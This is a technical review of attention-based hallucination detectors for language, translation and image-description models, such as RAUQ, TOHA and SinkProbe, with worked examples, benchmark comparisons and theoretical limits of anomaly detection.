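Whether wrong answers have more or less self-attention than right ones may depend on the model. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) compared the two head by head. Wrong answers had more self-attention in most heads of Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B. They had less in most heads of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, although the difference was less significant in those models. If this holds generally, a threshold direction that works for one model could rank another model's answers backwards.

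Binkowski and colleagues tested the raw score on four models and seven datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.77 and averaged 0.70. A classifier trained on the same log-determinants, but with labels, did better on all 28 model-dataset pairs and averaged 0.79.

### RAUQ

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, look at how much each token attends to the one before it. In one example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The model's answer included a falcon, but the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the previous token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the attention weight dropped sharply.

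Most heads showed no such pattern, and averaging over all the heads in a layer largely hid it. Attention to tokens more than two places back hardly differed between correct and incorrect answers. The researchers therefore built their detector, RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification), on one head per layer and one weight per token. It scores an answer of *N* tokens as follows:

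1. In each layer *l*, select the head $h_l$ with the highest average attention to the previous token over the answer.
2. Compute a confidence for each token from the model's probability for it, $s_i$, and the confidence of the token before it:

$$c_l(1) = s_1, \qquad c_l(i) = \alpha\, s_i + (1-\alpha)\, a^{l,h_l}_{i,i-1}\, c_l(i-1)$$

3. Compute the layer's uncertainty as the average negative logarithm of these confidences:

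$$u_l = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log c_l(i)$$

4. Take the highest $u_l$ over the middle third of the layers as the final score.

The constant α balances the token's own probability against the confidence carried over. It is 0.2 for base models and 0.9 for instruction-tuned models. For instruction-tuned models, $s_i$ is based on the entropy of the model's predictions instead of the token's probability.

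Suppose a base model gives the three tokens of an answer the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The first confidence is 0.9. If the attention from the second token to the first is 0.7, the second confidence is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66. If the attention from the third token to the second then drops to 0.1, the third confidence is 0.21, compared with 0.53 if attention had stayed at 0.7. The drop raises the layer's uncertainty from 0.38 to 0.69, even though the token probabilities are the same.

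The recurrence also makes the score depend on answer length. If a model gives every token a probability of 1 and the attention stays at 0.7, the confidence still falls from 1 towards 0.45 as the answer continues. The uncertainty therefore rises from 0 for a one-token answer to about 0.79 for a very long one.

RAUQ doesn't use a reference distribution either, since it treats weak attention to the previous token as suspicious in itself. Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested versions that compare each weight with the selected head's average earlier in the same answer. These versions come closest to using a learned baseline for normal attention, but they improved results only on some datasets and not on average.

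Selecting the heads requires no labels, and choosing the best head in each layer with a small labelled set gave similar results. However, the researchers chose α = 0.2 using a small sample of outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, which required some measure of answer quality. They used the same value for every base model and dataset.

RAUQ was tested on twelve datasets, seven for question answering, three for summarisation and two for translation. The main measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which tracks how the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the user rejects the most uncertain ones, up to half of them. Random rejection scores 0, and rejecting the worst answers first scores 1. Averaged over four base models, RAUQ scored 0.384, perplexity 0.357 and LLM-Check 0.106. Perplexity ranks answers the same way as sequence log-probability.

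RAUQ with α = 1 is equivalent to perplexity, so attention and the recurrence together add only 0.027. Another experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, also suggests that the probabilities contribute most of the performance:

| Score | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| LLM-Check | 0.069 |
| LLM-Check on answer tokens only | 0.101 |
| The same, with RAUQ's selected heads | 0.144 |
| RAUQ | 0.413 |

The attention term may work without attention weights, because replacing them with a gradient-based measure of each token's influence lowered the ratio by only 0.4% on average.

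These figures measure general quality, which is broader than hallucination. For translation, COMET measured quality, so a detector is penalised if it rates a clumsy but faithful translation as reliable. RAUQ adds less than 1% to generation time, so even a small gain over perplexity may be worthwhile.

### TOHA

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Yugay and colleagues, 2025) introduces TOHA, a detector designed for answers that should be based on a document in the prompt. TOHA measures how closely the response is connected to the prompt in a single attention head. It treats the attention map as a graph whose points are tokens, where the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention weight between them. It sets the distances between prompt tokens to zero, which in effect merges them into one point. It then finds the minimum spanning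 forest, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. The score is this total length divided by the number of response tokens.

Take a prompt of two tokens and a response of three, with these invented weights:

| | P1 | P2 | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | – | – |
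| R2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | – |
| R3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The cheapest links are:

- R1 to P1, at 1 − 0.70 = 0.30
- R2 to R1, at 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, because a direct link to the prompt would cost 0.90
- R3 to P2, at 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, because links to R1 and R2 would cost 0.90 and 0.80

The total is 1.40 and the score is 0.47. If R3 instead put 0.70 of its attention on itself, 0.10 on each of the other response tokens and 0.05 on each prompt token, its shortest link would have length 0.90 and the score would rise to 0.53.

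The score lies between 0 and 1, and changing every weight by at most ε changes the score by at most ε. However, it can miss an invented continuation. R2 hardly uses the prompt, but it gets a short link because it attends to R1, which is close to the prompt.

TOHA doesn't need labels to calculate a score, but it uses them to choose its attention heads. For each head, Bazarova and colleagues average the scores of hallucinated and grounded answers separately, then rank the heads by the difference. They then average the scores of the top one to six heads, choosing the number that gives the highest AUROC on another annotated set. TOHA is therefore training-free only in the sense that it doesn't fit a classifier.

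Labels from one task may be enough to choose heads for others. Bazarova and colleagues listed the four best heads for each of three datasets, and in both Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, two heads appeared on all three of the model's lists. The chosen heads probably don't carry over between models, though. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratios of heads in the same positions in these two models and found a correlation of only 0.04 for the same hallucinated token.

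LEMON is a neural network that takes attention maps as input, and its output does not depend on the order of heads within a layer. Bar-Shalom and colleagues train it on labelled answers from some language models and apply it to others. In tests involving 16 models, it beat the strongest alternative by up to 14 points of AUROC. Someone with a new model would need no labels for that model, but would still depend on labels collected for other models.

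### Attention dispersion

More and Pawar, in their September 2026 paper, propose a score based on how much attention entropy varies between layers. If $E_l$ is the average entropy of the heads in layer *l* at one output step, and $\bar{E}$ is the average over all *L* layers, the dispersion is the standard deviation

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(E_l - \bar{E}\right)^2}$$

The reference is the model's own average entropy at that step. For example, four layers with entropies of 1, 1, 3 and 3 have an average of 2 and a dispersion of 1.

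More and Pawar call this temporal dispersion and link it to unstable reasoning, but the formula doesn't measure change over time. If all four layers had an entropy of 1 at one step and 3 at the next, the dispersion would be zero at both. Conversely, a model with large but constant differences between its layers would look unstable.

*Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention* examines how attention changes during generation. It treats attention as a signal and finds that hallucinated tokens are associated with rapid fluctuations in that signal. In the German-English translation model, by contrast, attention barely moved between source tokens when the model produced fully detached hallucinations.

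More and Pawar tested their method on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They compared features based on attention with features based on the model's output probabilities:

| Benchmark | Model | AUROC, output features | AUROC, attention features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.690 | 0.699 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.626 | 0.675 |
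| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.582 | 0.658 |

These results come from trained classifiers, and dispersion is only one of several attention features they use. The paper doesn't give the AUROC of dispersion alone, so it provides no evidence for its claim that the score works without training. The largest gain was measured on only 254 solutions. More and Pawar split them into training and test sets ten ways, and their confidence interval is probably too narrow because the same solutions appear in every split.

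### Distance from uniform with a trained probe

van Dijk also measures distance from uniform attention, but he needs labelled answers to learn how much weight each head should get. A classifier of this kind, trained on a model's internal features, is often called a probe. He tested three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. AUROC was 0.89–0.91 on TruthfulQA, 0.84–0.85 on TriviaQA, 0.78–0.80 on HotpotQA and 0.77–0.95 on GSM8K.

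The probe selected different heads on different datasets, and no head was selected on all four. Removing the 50 heads with the largest weights and retraining didn't lower AUROC, which suggests that many heads carry overlapping information.

Part of the signal exists before the model answers. A probe using only attention within the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.77 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.87 using attention from the answer. The probe may partly be detecting difficult questions, which helps predict errors but isn't evidence that the model produced the answer in an unusual way.

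For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, van Dijk compares his probe on Mistral-7B with other methods:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| van Dijk's probe | 0.78 |
| TOHA | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 |
| Perplexity | 0.55 |
| LLM-Check | 0.48 |

Semantic entropy generates several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ.

Only the first figure is van Dijk's own. He copied the others from a paper by Bazarova and colleagues, so the methods may not have scored the same answers. The model version may also differ, since van Dijk used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and the first version of the TOHA paper used v0.1. Van Dijk marked answers by matching text, while Bazarova and colleagues used GPT-4o to label two of their datasets. TOHA's figure has a standard deviation of 0.08, which is larger than the difference between its figure and the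 probe's. The table gives a rough comparison of the methods, but it can't show how much of the lead comes from the KL divergence and how much from the probe's use of labels.

### SinkProbe and the role of attention sinks

SinkProbe, by Binkowski and colleagues, also needs labels. For each head, it computes the average attention that each token receives from later tokens, keeps the few highest values, and gives them to a logistic regression. It had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, averaging about 0.82. Training a classifier on LLM-Check's features added 0.09 to the raw score, and SinkProbe was only 0.03 above that classifier, so labels mattered more than the choice of attention feature in this comparison.

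Binkowski and colleagues argue that earlier detectors were implicitly measuring attention sinks. In LLM-Check, each row of attention weights sums to 1, so a token that puts 0.8 of its attention on a sink has at most 0.2 left for itself, and its term in the score can't exceed log 0.2, or −1.61. In TOHA, a sink in the prompt gives response tokens a short link to it. If every response token puts 0.9 of its attention on the beginning-of-sequence token, the score is at most 0.1, even if the model didn't use the document. Sinks also affect the lookback ratio, since attention to a sink in the prompt raises the prompt's share and attention to one in the response lowers it.

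The relation is exact for only one earlier method, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Each eigenvalue equals a token's sink score minus its attention to itself. For the other methods, the argument shows that sinks can influence the score, but so can any heavily attended token.

The tokens that SinkProbe relies on most also may not be sinks in the usual sense. Unlike typical sinks, they seem to have large value vectors, so attending to them affects the model's computation. Binkowski and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and suggest changing how sinks form to see whether hallucinations change.

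### What takes the place of a reference set

| Detector | Reference for normal attention | Use of labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Check | None | Often to choose a layer and threshold |
| RAUQ | None | To choose α once |
| TOHA | The prompt of the same input | To choose up to six heads |
| Attention dispersion | The average over layers at the same step | To train the classifier in the published tests |
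| van Dijk's probe | Uniform attention | To weight every head |
| SinkProbe | None | To weight every feature |

Wass-to-Data would be hard to apply directly to large language models because it compares attention position by position. That makes some sense for translation, where every input is a sentence to translate. But the tenth token of one LLM prompt may belong to an instruction and the tenth token of another to a document, so their attention weights aren't comparable.

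A reference set could store features that don't depend on position. Van Dijk's detector already describes every answer with one number per head, and SinkProbe uses a fixed number of sorted values. Someone could fit a model of normal values to either description without labels. However, large differences between prompts might hide the differences between right and wrong answers.

Another obstacle is that language models often answer hard questions wrongly. On one set of passages that contradict themselves, Qwen-2.5-7B's answers averaged only 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with the correct answer. Wass-to-Data can use unfiltered translations as references because few of them are hallucinations, but a reference set of unfiltered answers to hard questions would contain many errors, which the detector might learn to treat as normal.

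### Contradicted context and gaps in knowledge

That result comes from *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025), which tested detectors separately on two causes of error. In some tests, the model had to stick to a passage that contradicted known facts, contradicted itself or didn't contain the answer. In others, it was given no passage and had to recall facts from Wikipedia or acknowledge that it had no information about an invented entity.

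They also changed RAUQ so that it uses the average attention to all input tokens instead of the attention to the previous token. On six models, semantic entropy worked best for gaps in knowledge, where a model tends to give different answers each time. It worked poorly for problems with the passage, where the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer. The versions of RAUQ that average attention over the input or over all earlier tokens worked best there. For Qwen-2.5-7B on the self-contradictory passages, the AUROCs were:

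| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.469 |
| Perplexity | 0.504 |
| RAUQ | 0.709 |
| RAUQ with attention to the input | 0.722 |

The original RAUQ, which ignores attention to the input, does almost as well as versions that use it, even though such attention seems likely to reveal whether a model follows its context. Hajji and colleagues tuned α to maximise AUROC on the same benchmarks, which gives every version of RAUQ an advantage over methods without a setting to tune.

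The formula raises a bigger doubt. The total attention to *m* input tokens is at most 1, so the average is at most 1/*m*. With 400 input tokens and α = 0.2, the attention term adds at most 0.002 to a token's confidence, whereas a token with a probability of 0.8 contributes 0.16. Attention can therefore hardly affect the score. If the first token's confidence is just its probability, as in the original RAUQ, what remains is approximately

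$$u \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log s_i - \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\log\alpha$$

The first part ranks answers as perplexity does, and the second depends only on answer length. With α = 0.2, the second part is 0 for an answer of one token, 0.80 for two and 1.45 for ten. Perplexity alone performs at chance on these passages, so most of the improvement probably comes from answer length. Hajji and colleagues note that these average weights are very small, and say this is why averaging over the input gives nearly the same results as averaging over all earlier tokens. Using the total attention to the input, or testing answer length alone, would show whether attention contributes anything.

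### Reading a closed model's answers with an open model

Companies that offer access to closed models don't usually expose attention weights. A detector can instead use the attention of a second, open model that reads the prompt and the finished answer. This attention can show how the answer relates to the context when the second model processes both, but not how the closed model produced the answer.

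Volodichev and colleagues used Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters as readers. They trained probes on labelled answers, using the readers' attention, internal vectors and output probabilities. Adding attention features significantly improved detection in six of the twelve combinations of reader and benchmark, and never significantly worsened it.

They also asked nine language models of 4 to 9 billion parameters to judge the answers directly, and compared them with the probes by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught. The best probe on the 4-billion-parameter reader beat the strongest judge, Qwen3.5-9B, on two of the three benchmarks (0.776 against 0.755 on HaluBench and 0.674 against 0.655 on TRIVIA+). The judge had the higher AUROC on the third, RAGTruth QA (0.91 against 0.88 for the best probe on any reader). These results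 support reading a closed model's answers with a small open model, but they don't show that this works without labels.

The study also found that some benchmarks make detection too easy. HaluBench contains 14,900 answers, and 10,000 come from an older collection in which supported answers are mostly short names and hallucinated ones are long sentences. In that collection, word count alone detects hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.97. On the whole benchmark, a classifier given only the words of the answer reached 0.84.

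Volodichev and colleagues therefore kept equal numbers of supported and hallucinated answers of each length from the older collection. This left 6,008 answers in the benchmark and lowered the text-only classifier's AUROC to 0.66. A probe using only seven simple attention features did no better than that classifier, scoring between 0.63 and 0.66 depending on the reader. A probe using the strongest attention sinks in every head scored between 0.80 and 0.88.

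Attention scores that vary with text length could detect hallucinations partly by tracking length. Van Dijk checked for this on TriviaQA and found that simple properties such as answer length predicted correctness at close to chance level or were weakly related to it in the opposite direction.

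## Which errors the approach misses and which correct outputs it flags

An attention detector can catch only hallucinations whose attention differs from that of good outputs, and it will also flag correct outputs whose attention is unusual. A better distance measure or a cleaner reference set can reduce both kinds of error. But some errors arise because the detector learns only from good outputs, and no anomaly score can avoid those.

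### Why good outputs alone are not enough

Let $h_0(x)$ be the probability density of an attention pattern $x$ among correct outputs, and $h_1(x)$ its density among hallucinations. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the detector that catches the most hallucinations at any given false alarm rate flags the outputs with the highest likelihood ratio, $h_1(x)/h_0(x)$.

An anomaly score is computed without information about $h_1$, so it flags outputs where $h_0$ is low. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, point out that this is optimal if $h_1$ is constant, meaning anomalies are spread evenly over all possible patterns. If anomalies are very unevenly spread and overlap with normal cases, the detector can perform arbitrarily badly.

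Suppose a single number describes each output's attention. Good outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the anomaly score is the distance from 0. If hallucinations have the same mean but a standard deviation of σ, then

$$\frac{h_1(x)}{h_0(x)} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\exp\left(\frac{x^2}{2}\Big(1-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big)\right) \qquad\qquad \text{AUROC} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sigma$$

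where π is the usual constant. The last column of the table gives the AUROC when two such numbers describe each output.

| σ | Likelihood ratio with distance from the centre | AUROC, one number | AUROC, two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rises | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Stays constant | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Falls | 0.30 | 0.20 |

When σ is 0.5, the best detector would flag the outputs closest to the centre, whereas the anomaly score flags those farthest from it. The good outputs are the same in all three rows, so studying them more closely can't reveal which row applies. This reversal also happened in practice on the Nepali translations, where the share of ignored source words had an AUROC of only 0.29.

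Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove more generally that for essentially any score of a single example, there is some distribution of anomalies that the score detects no better than chance. For Wass-to-Unif, we can construct such a distribution by taking the source attention distributions of good translations and shuffling the weights within each one, so that (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) might become (0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3). The distance from uniform is 0.2 before and after. Wass-to-Unif would therefore miss a model that attended to the wrong words with a normal degree of concentration. Wass-to-Data could detect the change, but it misses other errors.

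### Two explanations from image models

Researchers ran into this problem with models that estimate how probable an image is. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of animals and vehicles. Flagging improbable images was therefore worse than chance at picking out the house numbers.

Zhang and colleagues blame inaccurate models. Collections of animal photographs presumably contain no house numbers, so an accurate model would give house numbers a probability of zero and detect them perfectly. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect model can fail, because density depends on how the data are represented. In one of their examples, almost all the pixels in an image are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is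 a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but the black pixels cover a range of colours 1,000 times as large, so both groups have the same density. A density threshold flags only the grey pixels, which a person would hardly notice.

Good and hallucinated outputs can have practically the same attention, and Zhang and colleagues show that no detector can perfectly separate two groups that overlap. Which outputs get flagged also depends on how attention is represented and compared. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, explain that calling anomalies "not concentrated" only makes sense relative to a reference distribution, and that nearest-neighbour density estimates implicitly use a uniform one. Wass-to-Data closely resembles such an estimate, since it averages the distances to the four nearest references.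 Removing an attention sink or changing the transport cost changes which patterns count as close together, and therefore which outputs look rare.

### Estimating what hallucinations look like

Scott and Blanchard propose a way to learn about anomalies without labelling any. It needs one sample of good outputs and another of unlabelled outputs that includes some hallucinations. If *r* is the hallucination rate and $h_X$ is the density of the unlabelled sample, then

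$$\frac{h_X(x)}{h_0(x)} = (1-r) + r\,\frac{h_1(x)}{h_0(x)}$$

The left-hand side increases with the likelihood ratio, so a classifier that learns to distinguish the two samples also learns the best ranking for hallucinations. This works even if hallucinations have typical attention, because they make the unlabelled sample more concentrated than the good sample.

This is difficult because hallucinations are rare. In the example with σ = 0.5, hallucinations are twice as dense as good outputs at the centre. If 0.2% of outputs are hallucinations, the unlabelled sample is only 0.2% denser there than the good sample. Detecting such a small difference at two standard errors would take about two million outputs from each sample in that region alone. The good sample also has to represent all good outputs. If it was selected using a quality metric, the classifier might learn which outputs score well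 on that metric instead of which are hallucinations.

A developer could also make an explicit guess about $h_1$. Wass-Combo already does this in part, since its first stage treats very concentrated attention as a sign of hallucination. A fuller version would train a classifier against artificial anomalies. This technique is common, and Steinwart and colleagues justify it if the artificial examples are sampled appropriately. For translation, the developer could force the model to reproduce translations of unrelated sentences and record its attention. Bérard and colleagues found that a mismatched pair produced an attention map like that of a hallucination. The classifier would still miss hallucinations that don't resemble the artificial ones.

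### Using the right passage but misstating it

Onyshchuk and colleagues distinguish retrieval failure, where the decoder attends to irrelevant tokens, from content misuse, where it attends to the right tokens but uses their information incorrectly. Distance from uniform attention can detect the first but not the second. For example, if an article reports that a court rejected an appeal and a summary says that the court accepted it, the decoder may have attended to the right sentence, including the word "rejected".

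They offer this distinction to explain their weak results on AggreFact, a benchmark of summaries with labels for whether the source article supports them. They tested 558 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and 558 of XSum articles. XSum summaries are more abstractive, meaning that they reword the article more freely. The comparison is with MiniCheck, a model that its developers trained with labels to judge whether a document supports a statement. The figures are balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 50%:

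| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention distance, T5-base | 57.2% | 57.6% | 57.4% |
| Attention distance, Flan-T5-large | 55.6% | 61.4% | 58.5% |
| MiniCheck | 69.9% | 74.3% | 72.1% |

Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, the attention detectors would have little practical use. If the T5-base detector were equally accurate on faithful and unfaithful CNN/DailyMail summaries, it would catch about 33 of the 57 unfaithful ones and wrongly flag about 214 of the 501 faithful ones. Under the same assumption, MiniCheck would catch about 40 and wrongly flag about 151.

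Even with labelled training data, the attention features were not reliable across datasets. The classifier trained on CNN/DailyMail scored 44.2% on the XSum test set, which is 2.7 standard errors below chance if that set is about evenly split between faithful and unfaithful summaries. The link between attention and faithfulness probably differs between the two datasets, so a rule that works on one can do worse than chance on the other.

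Content misuse is a plausible explanation for these results, but the study doesn't test it directly. A direct test would check whether the model attended to the relevant passage when it produced each error. A simpler possible explanation is that at least one of the two scoring models, T5-base and Flan-T5-large, was processing text it hadn't written, since both scored the same fixed set of benchmark summaries. That model's attention can't show what went wrong when another system wrote the summary.

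Summarisation errors and strongly detached translations may be about equally hard to detect with this kind of score. Onyshchuk and colleagues rank summarisation errors as harder because 57.4% is lower than the AUROC of 0.629 for the translations. But 57.4% is a balanced accuracy, which is usually lower than the same detector's AUROC. If the scores of detached and other translations were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.629 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 59% at the best threshold.

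The most direct remedy is an entailment check, where a second model judges whether the source supports each statement in the output. MiniCheck does this and can catch a reversed verdict regardless of where the summariser attended. However, it needs labelled training data and extra computing, and its average score of 72.1% still leaves many errors. Attention could help select the passages for the second model to check, but this would fail if the summariser had attended to the wrong ones.

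### Real and hallucinated objects in images

Models that describe images provide more direct evidence that errors can occur despite normal attention. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that also accepts images, to describe 500 photographs. They used a standard method to label each object it mentioned as real or hallucinated, and measured how much attention went to the image as the model produced each word.

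Attention to the image was highest in layers 20 to 27, where it did not differ systematically between real and hallucinated objects. In both cases, attention was concentrated on specific regions. Measuring attention to the image in those layers would therefore do little to distinguish real objects from hallucinated ones.

The content of the image regions the model attended to was more informative. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an internal vector to find the words the vector most resembles. When the model correctly mentioned a suitcase, the regions it attended to most yielded word fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a mobile phone, it attended to a blurry patch on the ground that didn't yield "phone".

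The researchers then covered the most attended regions of the image and generated the description again. About two-thirds of the hallucinations disappeared, and they attribute these to ambiguous parts of the image. The rest remained, and attention moved elsewhere. For example, because microwaves and kitchens often occur together, a model may mention a microwave in a kitchen that has none. Covering any part of an image can change its description, so a comparison with randomly covered regions would strengthen this interpretation.

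The detector built on these findings compares each object word with the words decoded from the three image tokens that received the most attention. Its F1 score was 0.79, against 0.68 for an earlier method based on the amount of attention in layers 5 to 18.

The amount of attention is still of some use for detecting hallucinations. The earlier method's alarms were correct 65% of the time, whereas only about 20% of the objects the model mentioned in a similar test were hallucinated. If the detection test had a similar proportion, 65% would be far better than chance. The finding of equal attention also applies only to the total in certain layers. Wang and colleagues did not measure distance from a reference distribution, so the way the attention is distributed could still differ.

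### Copied sentences and mild repetition

Guerreiro and colleagues examined the hallucinations that Wass-Combo missed on the German-English data, with the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on ordinary translations. They highlight exact copies of the source, mild repetitions, and translations classed as "strongly detached" that are only slightly detached.

When a model copies the source text instead of translating it, it follows the source closely, so its attention map is mostly diagonal, like that of a word-for-word translation. Attention therefore can't reveal the error. The annotators labelled these copies as fully detached, although the source supports everything in them. "Untranslated text" would arguably be a more accurate label.

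As a remedy, Guerreiro and colleagues suggest string matching, which compares the output with the source character by character. This takes little compute and catches every exact copy, but it would need exceptions for names, product codes and other text that should stay the same. A language identifier could catch longer passages that the model copied with small changes.

Mild repetition is harder to detect with simple rules. The model translated the German "Design und Formgebung", two words that both refer to design, as "design and design". Another translation contains the phrase "puts the par value before the par value". In a sentence of a dozen tokens, one repeated phrase changes only a few rows of the attention map and barely affects the length.

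The researchers also tried an older rule for severe repetition. It flags a translation if CometKiwi ranks it in the worst 1% and its most repeated four-word phrase occurs at least two more times than the most repeated four-word phrase in the source. This rule also missed more than 90% of the repetitive hallucinations that Wass-Combo missed. A rule for single repeated words would catch more of them, but it would also flag correct phrases such as "more and more".

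A quality estimation model is probably the better remedy. One such model, CometKiwi, detected oscillatory hallucinations better than Wass-Combo overall, but it might do worse on the mild ones alone. Some mild cases look more like ordinary translation errors than hallucinations, so a user may not mind missing them.

### Errors the model makes often

If a model makes the same error often enough, the detector treats it as normal. A hallucination can get a low Wass-to-Data score if the reference sample contains four others with nearly the same attention. If such cases make up 0.2% of the available references, a sample of 1,000 contains at least four of them about 14% of the time. At 1%, this rises to 99%.

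The length filter can make this worse for stock sentences, because it compares an eight-token translation only with other eight-token translations. If a model produces the same eight-token hallucination in 0.05% of its outputs, and 5% of all its outputs have eight tokens, the hallucination makes up 1% of the references for its length. For the detector to miss it, the attention distributions also have to be similar, which is less likely if the source sentences differ in length.

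Using references of any quality did little harm on the German-English data, lowering AUROC by less than a point. It would matter more for a model that often repeats the same few sentences. A developer could keep only one reference for each distinct output, which requires no labels. Filtering the references with a quality metric also helps, unless the metric tends to miss the same errors. Neither measure would be enough for a language model answering hard questions, where wrong answers can be common and all different.

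### False facts with no source

When a language model answers a question without a source document, an error can't show up as low attention to the source. The model may attend to the question in the same way whether it recalls the right answer or a wrong one, so the approach may miss the error.

The attention behind a correct output and an incorrect one can be identical, because a language model computes its attention before it selects the next token. Suppose a model has written "The ship sank in" and assigns a probability of 60% to "1912" and 40% to "1913", each as a single token. If it samples from these probabilities, the attention that led to the choice is the same whichever year it selects, and only the attention computed afterwards can differ. The probabilities do reflect the uncertainty, which helps to explain why detectors such as RAUQ include them.

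Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a theoretical version of this problem in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Their detector receives an endless list of true statements, can check whether the model would produce any given statement, and must eventually determine whether everything the model produces is true. They prove that this is possible only if the detector could also identify the exact set of true statements from a collection of candidate sets. Most collections don't allow this.

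For example, suppose the true statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit, and the model can produce every whole number. After seeing 1 to 100, the detector can't tell whether 101 is false or just hasn't appeared yet. However many examples it sees, the same doubt remains about the next number. If the true statements are instead the multiples of an unknown number, the detector can eventually find that number by taking the greatest common divisor of the examples, although Karbasi and colleagues use this case as their example of an impossible one.

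If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, the task becomes possible for every countable collection. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that labelled errors are essential. Their result supports the general argument about likelihood ratios, but it doesn't rule out useful attention detectors. The detector in the theorem has no access to the model's internal workings, and its verdict on the model as a whole must eventually become correct and stay correct. A practical detector only needs to rank individual answers better than chance.

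A user can retrieve a relevant document and check whether it supports the answer, instead of judging directly whether the answer is true. Without a document, semantic entropy can help detect errors, but not false claims that the model repeats consistently.

### Correct outputs with unusual attention

*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that rare cases aren't necessarily interesting. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a related objection to detectors that use a classifier's uncertainty or internal features to decide whether an input is unfamiliar. Unusual attention, likewise, may not indicate a hallucination, because attention varies for many unrelated reasons. Guerreiro and colleagues' error analysis concentrates on missed hallucinations, so there is less evidence about which correct translations cause false alarms,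 although the formulas show where to expect them.

Unusual formatting is one likely reason that the method flags correct translations. Suppose a source has 40 tokens, 30 of which are web markup that the translation should leave out. A correct translation with attention spread evenly over the other ten gets a Wass-to-Unif score of 0.75. A decoder that ignored three-quarters of an ordinary sentence would get the same score. Removing the markup before translation would solve this.

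A correct translation can also score high because its length is unusual. A ten-token source might have a 30-token translation if the translation spells out abbreviations. Wass-to-Data would then compare it with translations of roughly 30-token sources. If attention in those references is spread evenly, the translation's distance from them is at least 7. A normal-length translation of the same source that attended only to the last token would be 4.5 from references with evenly spread attention. The correct translation would therefore score higher than a likely hallucination. Selecting references by source length would avoid this, but would lose the extra help in detecting repetitive loops.

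Attention can differ as much between target languages as between good and bad translations. Mutisya and Mugane found that the end-of-sentence token received between 78% and 87% of the attention, depending on the language NLLB-200 was translating into. Suppose a source has 20 tokens and the rest of the attention is spread evenly over the other 19. The distance between a translation with a 78% share and one with an 87% share is then 0.90. A hallucination that kept the 87% share but put all the remaining attention on the tenth token would be only 0.62 from the normal 87% translation. A detector that used one language's references for another could therefore rank a normal translation as more suspicious than a hallucination. Using separate reference sets for each translation direction, as Dale and colleagues did in their tests, prevents this kind of error.

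A reference that suits one task can be inappropriate for another. A translation should cover its whole source, but a summary should leave most of it out. If a good one-sentence summary draws evenly on 50 tokens of a 1,000-token article, its Wass-to-Unif score is 0.95. A summary produced with attention spread evenly over the whole article would score 0 and look normal, even if it was wrong. References from good summaries would be more suitable, but they would have to account for where the important information appears in each article.

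*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* recommends measuring rarity in a representation that keeps meaningful differences and drops the others. For attention, this could mean removing the effects of source length, language and formatting before computing a distance. Le Lan and Dinh caution that even a representation containing only relevant information doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking, so the chosen representation still needs testing on real hallucinations.

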